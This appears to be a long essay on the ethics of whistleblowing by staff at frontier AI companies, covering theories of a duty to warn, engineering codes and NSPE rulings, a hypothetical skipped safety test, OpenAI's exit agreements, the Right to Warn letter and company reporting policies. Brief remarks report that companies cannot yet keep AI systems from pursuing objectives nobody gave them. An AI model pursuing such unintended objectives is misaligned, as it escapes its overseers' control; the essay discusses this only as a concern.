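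She took the job voluntarily, though her visa makes it much harder for her to leave than for most of her colleagues. Her evidence about the log is good, but another team may have run the test on a system she can't see. If so, her belief that the company is doing something seriously wrong is false, at least about the test, and she has no duty to reveal anything. She can't tell whether condition six holds, so under the theory she has a strong reason to find out before she accuses anyone. Asking the board would help her find out, and if the board corrected the report, that would also end her part in the wrong.

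If the board refuses, her duty is to correct the false impression that she helped to create. Davis accepts disclosure to someone who can act for the public, so she could tell a regulator that the log contains no run on the final version. She need not claim that the model is dangerous or that the executives are corrupt. If her manager asks her to prepare another report with the same gap, she should refuse, whatever she decides about the first one. Refusing would keep her from taking part in another deception, but it would not correct the report that is already public.

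On Ceva and Bocchiola's view, she had a duty as soon as she noticed the gap, because her role exists partly to make the release report accurate. She did what the role required when she told her manager and used the anonymous line. The manager's answer that leadership had made the decision doesn't end her duty, because it doesn't explain why the report omits the version tested. Her next step is again to go to the board. Three weeks is too short to conclude that the company cannot correct itself, but if it never answers her, she will have good evidence that it can't.

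### Uninvolved colleagues and people who quit

Suppose a colleague who maintains the company's payroll software sees the same log and the same message from the release manager. On the harm view, he and the engineer have equally strong reasons to speak, provided they have the same evidence, chance of being believed and amount to lose. On the complicity theory, only the engineer has a duty, because his work has nothing to do with the report. If payroll counted as contributing "more or less directly" to everything the company does because it keeps the company running, cleaning would count too, and the duty would fall on every employee. It is better to accept that he took no part in the deception but must still speak if the danger is grave enough. He would also have some duty on Ceva and Bocchiola's view, at least to report the gap internally, since he holds a role in the same organisation.

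The complicity theory handles cases with many participants better than De George's theory does. When only a joint warning from 500 employees could stop a disaster, De George's fifth condition excuses all of them. Under Davis's theory, each employee who helped build the system must answer for her own contribution, however little her warning would change the outcome.

Quitting is a harder problem for Davis because his conditions apply only to current members of an organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they exclude people whom almost everyone calls whistleblowers, such as Jeffrey Wigand of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. The engineer could apparently escape her duty by resigning and staying silent, even while the report she worked on continued to mislead readers. A duty based only on her job would also end when she resigned. On the harm view, she keeps her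 duty as long as she knows something that could protect people.

Davis could fix this by dropping the requirement of current membership and letting past work count. Someone who helped create a false impression has a reason to correct it even after she leaves the organization, just as a person who told a lie still has a reason to correct it after moving to another town. With that change, an engineer who resigned would no longer contribute to future reports, but she would still owe the public a correction of the one she helped produce.

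## The view that protecting the public is a professional duty

Most people expect a doctor to object when her hospital endangers patients, regardless of her contract. Engineering societies hold that anyone who practises engineering has a similar duty to put public safety ahead of the employer's wishes. If building frontier AI is engineering, or enough like it, the engineer in the skipped-test example had this duty from her first day at work, before she saw the test log or helped with the report.

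### How public safety became "paramount"

The duty is more recent than the profession. The first code of the American Society of Civil Engineers covered only how engineers should treat one another and their clients (ASCE, 2007). The society did not adopt a duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" until 1976. In the same decade it removed two of its six original rules, because the US Justice Department had secured a decree against codes that banned price competition. A court also made the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers, drop its ban on competitive bidding. The rule on public safety can require an engineer to defy her employer, which is hard to explain if professions write codes to protect their incomes, as a sceptic could conclude from the bans on price competition.

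Most engineering codes now describe public safety as "paramount", and Davis (1998), in *Engineering and ethics*, notes that many disputes in the field are about how to interpret the word. Taken literally, it would mean that no saving could justify even a small loss of safety. Engineers could then never finish a bridge, because one more test would always make it slightly safer.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on real and hypothetical cases, doesn't read it that way. Its 1996 opinion *Software Design Testing* concerns an engineer whose software would help run nuclear and water facilities. The software passed the existing tests but might fail a stricter draft standard, and further testing would take at least six months and put the company behind its competitors. The board accepted that someone has to balance safety against cost, but it held that the engineer's obligation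 was to recommend the tests, explain why they were needed, and keep the company's finances out of that technical judgement. This is close to De George's view that engineers should tell managers what they find but not set policy. The board and De George differ on what an engineer must do when managers ignore the advice.

### Three codes compared

NSPE last revised its code in 2019. The codes of IEEE, a society for electrical and computer engineers, and ACM (2018), a society for computing professionals, apply more directly to people who write software.

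| | What triggers a duty to report | Whom to tell | Going public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPE | Someone overrules the engineer in circumstances that "endanger life or property" | The employer or client, and "such other authority as may be appropriate" | Not required |
| IEEE | Factors that "might endanger the public or the environment" | Not specified | Not specified, though "disclose promptly" could include it |
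| ACM | "Any signs of system risks that might result in harm" | The appropriate parties, with leaders given a chance to act | "May be necessary" if leaders do not act |

None of the three codes clearly requires anyone to talk to a newspaper. An engineer who promptly told her manager about a danger could claim to have followed IEEE's rule, even though it sounds the most demanding. NSPE's rule applies in fewer situations but is firmer when it does, because the engineer must go to another authority if one is appropriate. ACM sets the lowest threshold for an internal report but is more cautious about whistleblowing. It warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful" and asks people to assess the situation carefully first.

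ACM is also the only one of the three with a rule written for machine learning, which says members should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of such systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently as it changes, or not deploy it. Releasing a model after two more months of training without repeating the weapons test would be hard to reconcile with that rule. ACM is even more direct about refusing work, saying that a professional's own ethical judgement "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment".

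Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who led the drafting, on whether programmers should help with things that are bad for society: "The code answers that question a thousand times." The code does answer it, but programmers still have to work out which things are bad for society. A researcher who thinks her careful company must stay ahead of reckless rivals can appeal to public safety as sincerely as a colleague who wants the company to stop.

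### Danger, waste and threats

NSPE's board has had to decide which concerns are serious enough to create a duty. In a 1982 case, an engineer at a defence company kept urging his managers to reject a subcontractor's work, which he thought would cost the government too much and arrive late. They put him on probation and warned him he might lose his job. NSPE concluded that he had an "ethical right" to keep objecting or to go to the authorities, as a matter of personal conscience, but no obligation to do either. The code required engineers to report and withdraw only when the public was in danger.

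Six years later the board considered a case in which the public was in danger. A city's chief engineer told the city administrator that the sewage system could not cope if food factories discharged their waste during the rainy season. He ordered her to discuss the problem only with him. After she spoke privately to city council members, he removed her responsibility for the system and threatened to dismiss her. She kept quietly advising the technician who replaced her. When heavy storms came, the waste ponds were about to overflow into the river, and state law required this to be reported to the state's water pollution authority.

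NSPE's board found that she had failed in her duty. After trying several times to persuade her superiors, she should have known that the "proper authorities" were state officials. Her silence appeared to make her an "accessory" to what the administrator did. The board could not say exactly when she should have reported, but suggested it was when she was reasonably certain that nobody in the city would act and judged that the public was probably in danger.

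This standard is much easier to meet than De George's conditions on proof and success, but the engineer only had to tell a regulator, which could inspect the ponds itself. The board was also stricter about sacrifice. It acknowledged that engineers who report dangers often lose their jobs, but said this did not change its answer. One of its reasons was that staying silent damages "the image and interests of all engineers", which is a rather weak reason compared with the danger to people who live along the river.

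Two other rulings concern engineers who threatened to make a report. In 2005 NSPE's board considered an engineer who wanted his employer to adopt his design for a machine. When his supervisor rejected it as too expensive, he said he might report the company's illegal waste disposal, which had nothing to do with the design. The board ruled that his motive made the threat unethical, but that he still had a duty to the public to report the disposal.

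The second ruling is less convincing. In NSPE's *Public Welfare*, an engineer at a medical equipment company suspected that a misplaced valve on a respirator could expose infants to dangerously high pressure. He told a manager, but a month later the company had changed nothing and hundreds of the respirators were on the market. When the manager said a design team was looking into it, the engineer replied that he would have to go to a federal regulator unless the company acted promptly. The board ruled that this ultimatum was also unethical, because he was not an expert on respirators and had not tried other internal routes.

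The board had a fair point that he should first have asked what the design team was doing. But unlike a blackmailer, who offers silence in exchange for a benefit, he wanted nothing for himself. He only told his manager what he would do if the danger continued, which gave the company a last chance to fix the valve before officials became involved. Similarly, an AI employee who honestly tells executives that she will go to a regulator if they do not run a test seems to do them a favour, provided she has already asked what they are doing about the danger.

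The board does side with engineers who have used internal channels. In NSPE's *Public Health and Safety*, a quality control engineer at a boiler manufacturer found that cheaper valves and switches could be unsafe. His supervisor overruled him, then fired him when he went to senior management. The board held that he was justified in giving the details to a federal agency, and that firing him was unethical.

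An engineer may have no duty to report a danger that the authorities already know about. NSPE's *Employment* summarises a 1992 case in which a state engineer refused to prepare a permit for a power plant because he believed it would break air pollution law. His department issued the permit anyway, and news coverage led to an investigation. The board decided that he did not have to tell officials what they had already learned. It also thought he would have been wrong to withdraw from the project, because he was needed there to keep refusing. By the same reasoning, AI employees have no professional duty to repeat that advanced AI might kill everyone, since their chief executives acknowledge this in public, but their duty would cover the facts that regulators cannot learn from anyone else.

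### What the rulings imply for the skipped test

In NSPE's *Public Health, Safety and Welfare* (2017), a company had finished its standard safety tests on a new consumer product. An engineer noticed that the product performed inconsistently and asked for more tests. The company refused because of the cost and delay, and no government or industry standard covered the product. The engineer later resigned and wondered whether he could speak at a public hearing on safety standards.

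The board thought the company's refusal was "not unreasonable" because there were no standards to guide it. The engineer could testify if he was competent, truthful and careful not to break any confidentiality agreement. If he honestly believed the product endangered the public, he should tell the relevant government agency.

Many employees of frontier AI companies are in nearly the same position. They want tests that no law or agreed standard requires, and their managers consider the existing tests sufficient. By the board's reasoning, a company may refuse without acting unethically. That seems too lenient toward a company whose product could cause a catastrophe, because nobody has yet written standards for new technologies. Still, the board did not treat the lack of a standard as a reason for the engineer to keep quiet.

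The engineer in the skipped-test example has a stronger case than he did, because her company had promised the test and its report may mislead readers. NSPE's code requires engineers to include all relevant information in their reports, to date them so readers know when they were current, and not to omit material facts. A release report that doesn't identify the version tested falls short of all three requirements.

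The 2017 opinion also cites an older case in which a company hired an engineer to study its waste discharge. He told the company that the discharge would push a body of water below the legal standard, and it paid him in full and told him not to write a report. The company then presented data at a public hearing to show the opposite. The board said that once the engineer learned of this, he had to give his findings to the authority. Together with the respirator ruling, this case suggests that the AI engineer should take the same steps as under the complicity theory, going first to her own board and then to a regulator. These rulings don't require her to tell a journalist.

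### Whether AI staff belong to a profession

NSPE wrote its code for engineers, and its board has tied the duty to licensing, since states license engineers to protect the public. Most people who build AI have no engineering licence, and they seldom need one because most US states exempt engineers who work on a private employer's own products. Texas has licensed software engineers, but in 1999 ACM left a joint effort to professionalise software engineering because it objected to licensing. Many AI staff trained as computer scientists, mathematicians or physicists and call themselves researchers.

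Without a licence to revoke, no one can do much to enforce the duty. ACM accepts complaints only about its own members, and it treats a violation of its code as inconsistent with membership. A researcher it expelled could keep the same job.

A licence can also help an engineer refuse. The state engineer in the pollution case asked his licensing board about the permit and learned that he might lose his licence if he prepared it. He could then give his superiors a reason for refusing that did not depend on his own opinion of the plant, although this did not stop the permit. An AI engineer who refuses to prepare a misleading report can cite only her conscience and her employer's policies.

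But the lack of a licence doesn't show that there is no moral duty. Most engineers who design cars in the United States don't need a licence either, and few people would say they owe drivers nothing. There are two proposed explanations of where the duty comes from if the state does not create it.

One argument is that the duty to protect the public comes from expertise and the public's reliance on it. ACM says that computing professionals are "in a position of trust" and so have a special responsibility to give honest evaluations to employers, users and the public. People who use an AI model cannot test it for dangerous abilities, so they depend on those who can, whether those experts call themselves engineers or scientists. Cleveland State University's textbook *Ethics & Professional Responsibility* treats protecting public welfare as the core moral commitment of both engineers and computer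 scientists.

When the public relies on experts, those experts have a duty to investigate. This answers an objection, close to Danley's, that the view is just the standard theory with "expert" in place of "person who knows". A passer-by has no duty to inspect bridges, but an engineer whose work assures people that a bridge is safe has to inspect it properly. The engineer in the example likewise had to find out which version of the model her company had tested, even before she suspected anything. Employees therefore can't escape a duty to warn by never opening the file. The argument is much weaker for a researcher who designs training methods and whose assurances nobody relies on. She may know a great deal about AI, but the public hasn't been depending on her to say whether her company is moving too fast.

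The other reply is that people take on the duty voluntarily when they join a profession. ACM calls its code "a contract among ourselves as professionals". Davis has long defended a view of this kind, in which a code is a convention among engineers that makes good conduct easier for all of them. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe design achieves little if her manager can get a colleague to approve it. If nearly every engineer would refuse, the manager has nobody else to ask, and each engineer faces less pressure. Someone who calls herself an engineer and benefits from this arrangement would take unfair advantage of the others if she ignored the code when it became inconvenient.

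This account fits professions that already have such a convention. A convention also helps when refusing work seems pointless because someone else would do it, but AI staff do not yet have much of one. ACM writes that its code covers "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", which would include nearly everyone at a frontier AI company. But an organisation can't bind people to an agreement just by declaring that it covers them. A researcher who never joined ACM and never claimed to be an engineer can fairly say she never agreed to it.

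The duty is therefore strongest for staff who run safety tests, write release reports or otherwise vouch for a model, whatever their job titles. For other staff, the duty depends mostly on what they have agreed to, though they may still have a duty to prevent harm or to stop taking part in wrongdoing.

### How software engineers blow the whistle

*Whistleblowing in Software Engineering* (Hunt, 2024) examines what software engineers do when they come across wrongdoing or danger. For this doctoral research at Lancaster University, Hunt reviewed the literature, which had few studies of whistleblowing in real workplaces, and then interviewed practitioners about their experiences. To analyse their stories, she built a framework that classifies the situation, the people involved, the software work affected and the actions each person took. She selected three cases, from the health, transport and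 nuclear industries, and checked the accounts against other material.

The health case involved falsified test reports and a complaint to Britain's medical device regulator. In the transport case, the software could detect when a vehicle was having its emissions tested. The nuclear case involved problems with a system's design and testing, a leaked report and a public inquiry.

Hunt found that managers suppressed or covered up problems, breaching regulatory standards. People tampered with software and its records to remove or disguise evidence, and sometimes to leave evidence for others to find. Some experienced engineers sought help from professional bodies and regulators. Some junior staff kept quiet or confided in colleagues, and managers threatened others into going along with the wrongdoing. The people she interviewed wanted to uphold professional standards even when they suffered for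 it.

Three cases cannot show how common any of this is, and people who agree to discuss whistleblowing with a researcher probably care more about professional standards than most of their colleagues do. None of the cases comes from a frontier AI company. But the findings suggest that a professional body can be useful without any power to punish, because it gives a worried engineer someone outside the company to consult. They also suggest that junior staff are the least likely to use it. In the nuclear case the professional body suffered retaliation, so such a body would need some independence from the companies whose staff it advises.

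### A licence for people who build AI

NSPE (2021) asked the US standards agency NIST to include a person responsible for public safety in its framework for managing AI risk. This person would be a licensed engineer or have a comparable qualification, and could approve or reject an AI project's process and methods. In a position statement, NSPE (2023) went further and proposed that anyone who designs, develops or oversees AI that directly affects public safety should meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. The statement's current version adds people who deploy such systems.

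NSPE would benefit from making its members' qualification compulsory, and its proposal would be hard to apply to frontier AI. A licensing exam tests whether someone knows the accepted methods, but experts do not agree on how to show that a frontier model is safe. Hundreds of people contribute to a model, and licensing all of them would exclude many good researchers without making clear who is responsible for the release.

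The 2021 proposal is more promising because it gives one person the power to say no. Suppose the company in the skipped-test example could not release a model until a licensed employee had signed a statement that the company had tested the final version. To postpone the test until after launch, the release manager would have had to find someone willing to risk a career by signing a false statement. Executives could still pressure the licensed employee, who would depend on them for a salary. But she could refuse by pointing to the missing test, without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

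## The view that employees have a right to warn but no duty

An employee can have a duty to speak because she could prevent harm, because she took part in a wrong, or because of her profession. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a more modest demand in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called on AI companies to stop punishing people who warn about risks. The letter neither claimed nor denied that employees have a duty to warn, but it is a natural starting point for the view that employees may speak, that companies must not punish them for it, and that those who keep quiet do nothing wrong.

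### OpenAI's exit agreements

The letter followed a scandal over the documents OpenAI gave to departing staff. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a description of the agreement by Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen it. The agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

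*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, gives the fullest account. OpenAI seems to have threatened departing employees' equity in this way since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. Those who signed could not mention it, so they could not tell colleagues what to expect on leaving.

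Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI working mainly on forecasting, left in spring 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. On 11 May he wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so he was free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets.

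Piper published her report on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision, according to the posts quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper then published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed papers in April 2023 setting up the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Piper found passages in those papers that gave that company sweeping powers, though Altman may have signed them without reading them.

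OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees in a memo seen by CNBC that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit documents and released former staff from them, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo apparently kept his shares.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024), they alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any payment the government might offer them as whistleblowers. Transformer reported that OpenAI denied ever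 trying to stop staff from going to regulators. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it. AIWI found no public record of what the SEC did about the complaint.

### The letter and its four requests

Eleven of the letter's 13 signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*. Seven gave their names. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company had apologised less than two weeks earlier, so their anonymity suggests that its staff did not yet trust the apology. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

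The signers argued that AI companies knew much about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders did not. The companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervised them effectively, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

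They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
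4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The commitment on confidential information is the most radical, but the signers limited it. They agreed that nobody should release such information unnecessarily. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, employees should use it first and take confidential concerns to the public only if it fails. Until then, they remain free to go to the public directly.

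De George, by contrast, wanted employees to exhaust the internal channels regardless of their quality. Under the letter, whether employees must use those channels first depends on how good they are, which gives a company that fears leaks a reason to improve them. But the signers did not define "adequate", and a company will tend to think its own process qualifies. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its new safety committee. The letter asked for a process that also reaches regulators and independent experts, which an internal hotline does not.

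Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times's coverage. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the signers' agreements might have prevented them from saying more. That is plausible, but outsiders could not tell whether an employee who gave few details was withholding damning evidence or had none.

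### Freedom from blame and protection from punishment

An employee with a right to warn does nothing wrong by warning the public, and her employer must not punish her for it. The right does not oblige her to speak. The right to vote works the same way in many countries, where nobody may punish citizens for voting but no law requires them to vote.

An employee can be morally free to warn the public without being protected from punishment for it. Few people would have blamed Kokotajlo for criticising OpenAI in early May 2024, but he expected to lose most of his savings for keeping the option to do so. But protection doesn't make a careless warning blameless. Even if a company promised never to punish a warning, an employee who published instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would still deserve blame. The letter is mostly about protection, which a company can grant by changing its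 contracts.

One reason to give employees a right to warn but no duty is that experts disagree about the danger. Suppose two researchers carefully consider the same facts about a model, and one thinks releasing it would be reckless while the other thinks the risk is worth taking. If employees have a duty to warn about reckless releases and this release is reckless, the second researcher fails in that duty by staying silent, despite her careful thought. With only a right to warn, each can act on her own judgement, and whether either deserves blame doesn't depend on which of them is correct.

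A duty may also produce worse warnings. If people blame employees for silence, cautious employees will report weak suspicions to protect themselves, much as doctors order unnecessary tests because they fear lawsuits. Regulators would then have to find the serious reports among the defensive ones. Outsiders can also treat a voluntary warning as some evidence that the employee strongly believes it.

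The best argument for a right without a duty, however, is that it seems unfair for the public to demand that employees accept whatever consequences their employers impose for a warning, and to blame those who won't. Companies largely determine how severe those consequences are, and governments could limit them but have often failed to. Blaming employees also draws attention away from the executives and legislators who could reduce those consequences.

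But this argument weakens as employees become better protected. If a company kept all four commitments, its staff could warn the public at little risk, and fairness would not be much of a reason to excuse their silence. The signers' demands therefore support the no-duty view only while companies refuse to meet them.

### A right that nobody has to use

Critics can object that a right to warn protects no one if everybody chooses not to use it. OpenAI's exit agreements support this objection. Every employee who left had a moral right to refuse the terms and tell the public about them, but as far as is publicly known, nobody did so until Kokotajlo. On the view that employees have no duty to warn, those who signed and kept quiet did nothing wrong, even though each new leaver faced the same threat.

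The natural reply is that one person was enough. If *n* people know about a danger and each has an independent chance *p* of speaking, the chance that at least one speaks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each of 50 employees has a 5 percent chance of giving a warning, at least one will do so 92 percent of the time. Worries that many employees share seem to get out, as Mills showed with her report on unreleased models. A right to warn can protect the public even when nobody uses it, because executives who know that any of 50 people might talk have good reason to run the test.

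The reply is much weaker when few people know. With three people, the chance of a warning falls to 14 percent. Each person's chance of speaking up also isn't really independent of the others', because the same threat can frighten everyone at once, as OpenAI's terms seem to have done, and each person may wait for someone else to go first.

In the skipped-test example, perhaps only the engineer, the release manager and one colleague know that the log has a gap. If they have only a right to warn, the public has roughly a one in seven chance of hearing about it. It also seems odd that she would have a right to correct a misleading report she helped produce, but no duty to do so.

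The view is more convincing when applied to a researcher who thinks her whole company is moving too fast. Many of her colleagues know as much as she does, so if she stays silent, the public loses her opinion but could probably get the same facts from someone else.

### How far companies have met the requests

Companies have made the most progress on allowing criticism. Anthropic's standard severance agreements also contained non-disparagement terms. When people began discussing this publicly in July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, later scored them on whether they had made clear that such agreements cannot block safety warnings. AIWI reports that Anthropic received 10 out of 10 and OpenAI and Google 7 each, while Meta, xAI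 and three Chinese companies received zero. A zero meant that the company had published no such protection, which doesn't show that it silences anyone. OpenAI acknowledged to the institute that its confidentiality clauses could still affect some public disclosures.

Progress on anonymous reporting has been slower. OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns, then three pages long, in October 2024. Under the original rules, a complaint about a product launch or the direction of research went to the team responsible, which might be the team the employee was complaining about. The company also asked staff not to investigate concerns themselves.

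In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* also asks them to publish figures on how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and what happens to the people who make them. This demand is not unusual, since 54 percent of the 70 Dutch companies in a study AIWI cites published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Of the six AI companies in the campaign, only OpenAI had published its policy at the time. Transformer reported that another AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. The letter is hard to justify, since a company can describe its complaints procedure without giving away trade secrets.

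Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to publish one without a scandal or pressure from regulators, and the first to commit publicly to monitoring how well its system works. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own set of safety commitments. Staff can report anonymously, but their reports go to the executive in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. The signers had asked for a route to the board.

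In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page version that gives AI safety concerns their own procedure. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no way to appeal against an outcome, no published statistics and no assurance that an employee could enforce the company's promises in court. The main text also no longer includes the 2024 policy's ban on staff trying to identify anyone who had used the hotline anonymously. The new policy says OpenAI cannot see the data that would identify them, which is useful, but a manager could still guess who they are.

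Neither company has set up the channel that the signers described. OpenAI's compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches the board, and the policy names no independent expert organisation for staff to consult. AIWI tries to fill this gap with Third Opinion, a service that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by late January 2026, although Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies cover whistleblowing.

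It is harder to judge whether companies have a culture of open criticism. Some critics have done well. Neel Nanda, the only signer to give his name while working at one of the two companies, still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI signers now work at Anthropic. But many companies would like to hire these researchers, and outsiders don't know what happened to the anonymous signers.

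Other cases look worse. The main recent example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) is a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that objecting is dangerous even if OpenAI is telling the truth. By October, Koch, who is one of AIWI's leaders, was citing further dismissals at OpenAI as evidence against self-regulation (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

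AIWI warns staff to get legal advice before they report anything serious internally. It cites research in which people who reported internally made up more than 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers report internally first. About three quarters of those who received SEC awards had done so, according to the SEC's 2021 report. Internal reporters would therefore make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally were no riskier than going outside.

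There is little direct evidence of what AI staff think of these channels. One employee told AIWI that even asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A few quotations can't show how common such fears are. With Coventry University, AIWI has designed an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on what stops them from speaking up and how their employers handle concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but no results are available yet. Because staff choose whether to take part, the results may overrepresent people with a grievance.

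Companies have made the least progress on protecting staff who disclose confidential information publicly. The Future of Life Institute asked whether their policies protect those who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the strongest answer, that they broadly protect such disclosures. But OpenAI's accompanying note mentioned only disclosures to government agencies. Its current policy counts leaks to the media as misconduct, so OpenAI overstated the protection it gives.

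OpenAI's European staff are in a better position. An appendix to the 2026 policy acknowledges that EU law may protect them when they go public if the company or an authority has failed to act in time, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or lead to the destruction of evidence. This is close to what the signers wanted, but OpenAI included it because the law requires it.

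The engineer in the skipped-test example works in California, so the appendix would not help her. By the letter's standard, if her company's anonymous line reaches only company staff, it is inadequate, and she may tell the public about the skipped test now, as long as she reveals no more than necessary. If her company's rules resemble OpenAI's, the company could still fire her for leaking.

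## Whether to resign or to stay and press for change

Even an employee whose company would never punish her for speaking out has to decide whether to keep working there. The usual terms for her options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

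Managers pay more attention to a complaint when they fear that the person making it might leave. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, so the organisation loses its best critics. A frontier AI company can ignore a safety researcher who would never quit, but if all its worried researchers quit, none will be left inside to object.

Hirschman also described a trap for members of an organisation that harms the public. A member who leaves is still exposed to the harm, so she may stay to prevent the worst, and the worse things get, the more necessary she thinks her presence is. Hirschman was thinking partly of American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but did not resign. An AI researcher could keep reasoning this way until a disaster happened.

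An employee can also do both, by resigning and saying why.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints in full. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, first at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic.

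He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He did not think any private company should take such a gamble. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to pace their work, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

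Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct, and Gizmodo noted that he acknowledged he was revealing no secrets. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he called it "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His praise for Anthropic seems to conflict with his statement that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thought that joining the race was irresponsible however careful a company was.

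Two colleagues publicly supported much of Coxon's description of the industry but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at Anthropic believe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to make an AI much smarter than any human reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". According to Nolan, Marks said that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

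Anthropic did not immediately respond. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises. Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of AI's capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work could catch up. He proposed first giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. AI companies in democracies would then coordinate, and a worldwide agreement that included China would come later. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators straight away, without waiting for its rivals.

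Amodei and Coxon both thought the danger was extreme, but they disagreed about whether people who believe this may go on building AI. So paddo was mostly right that Amodei's agreement meant the dispute had never been about the facts.

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council that the leading companies do not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing objectives nobody gave them, and that the companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes" (Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026)).

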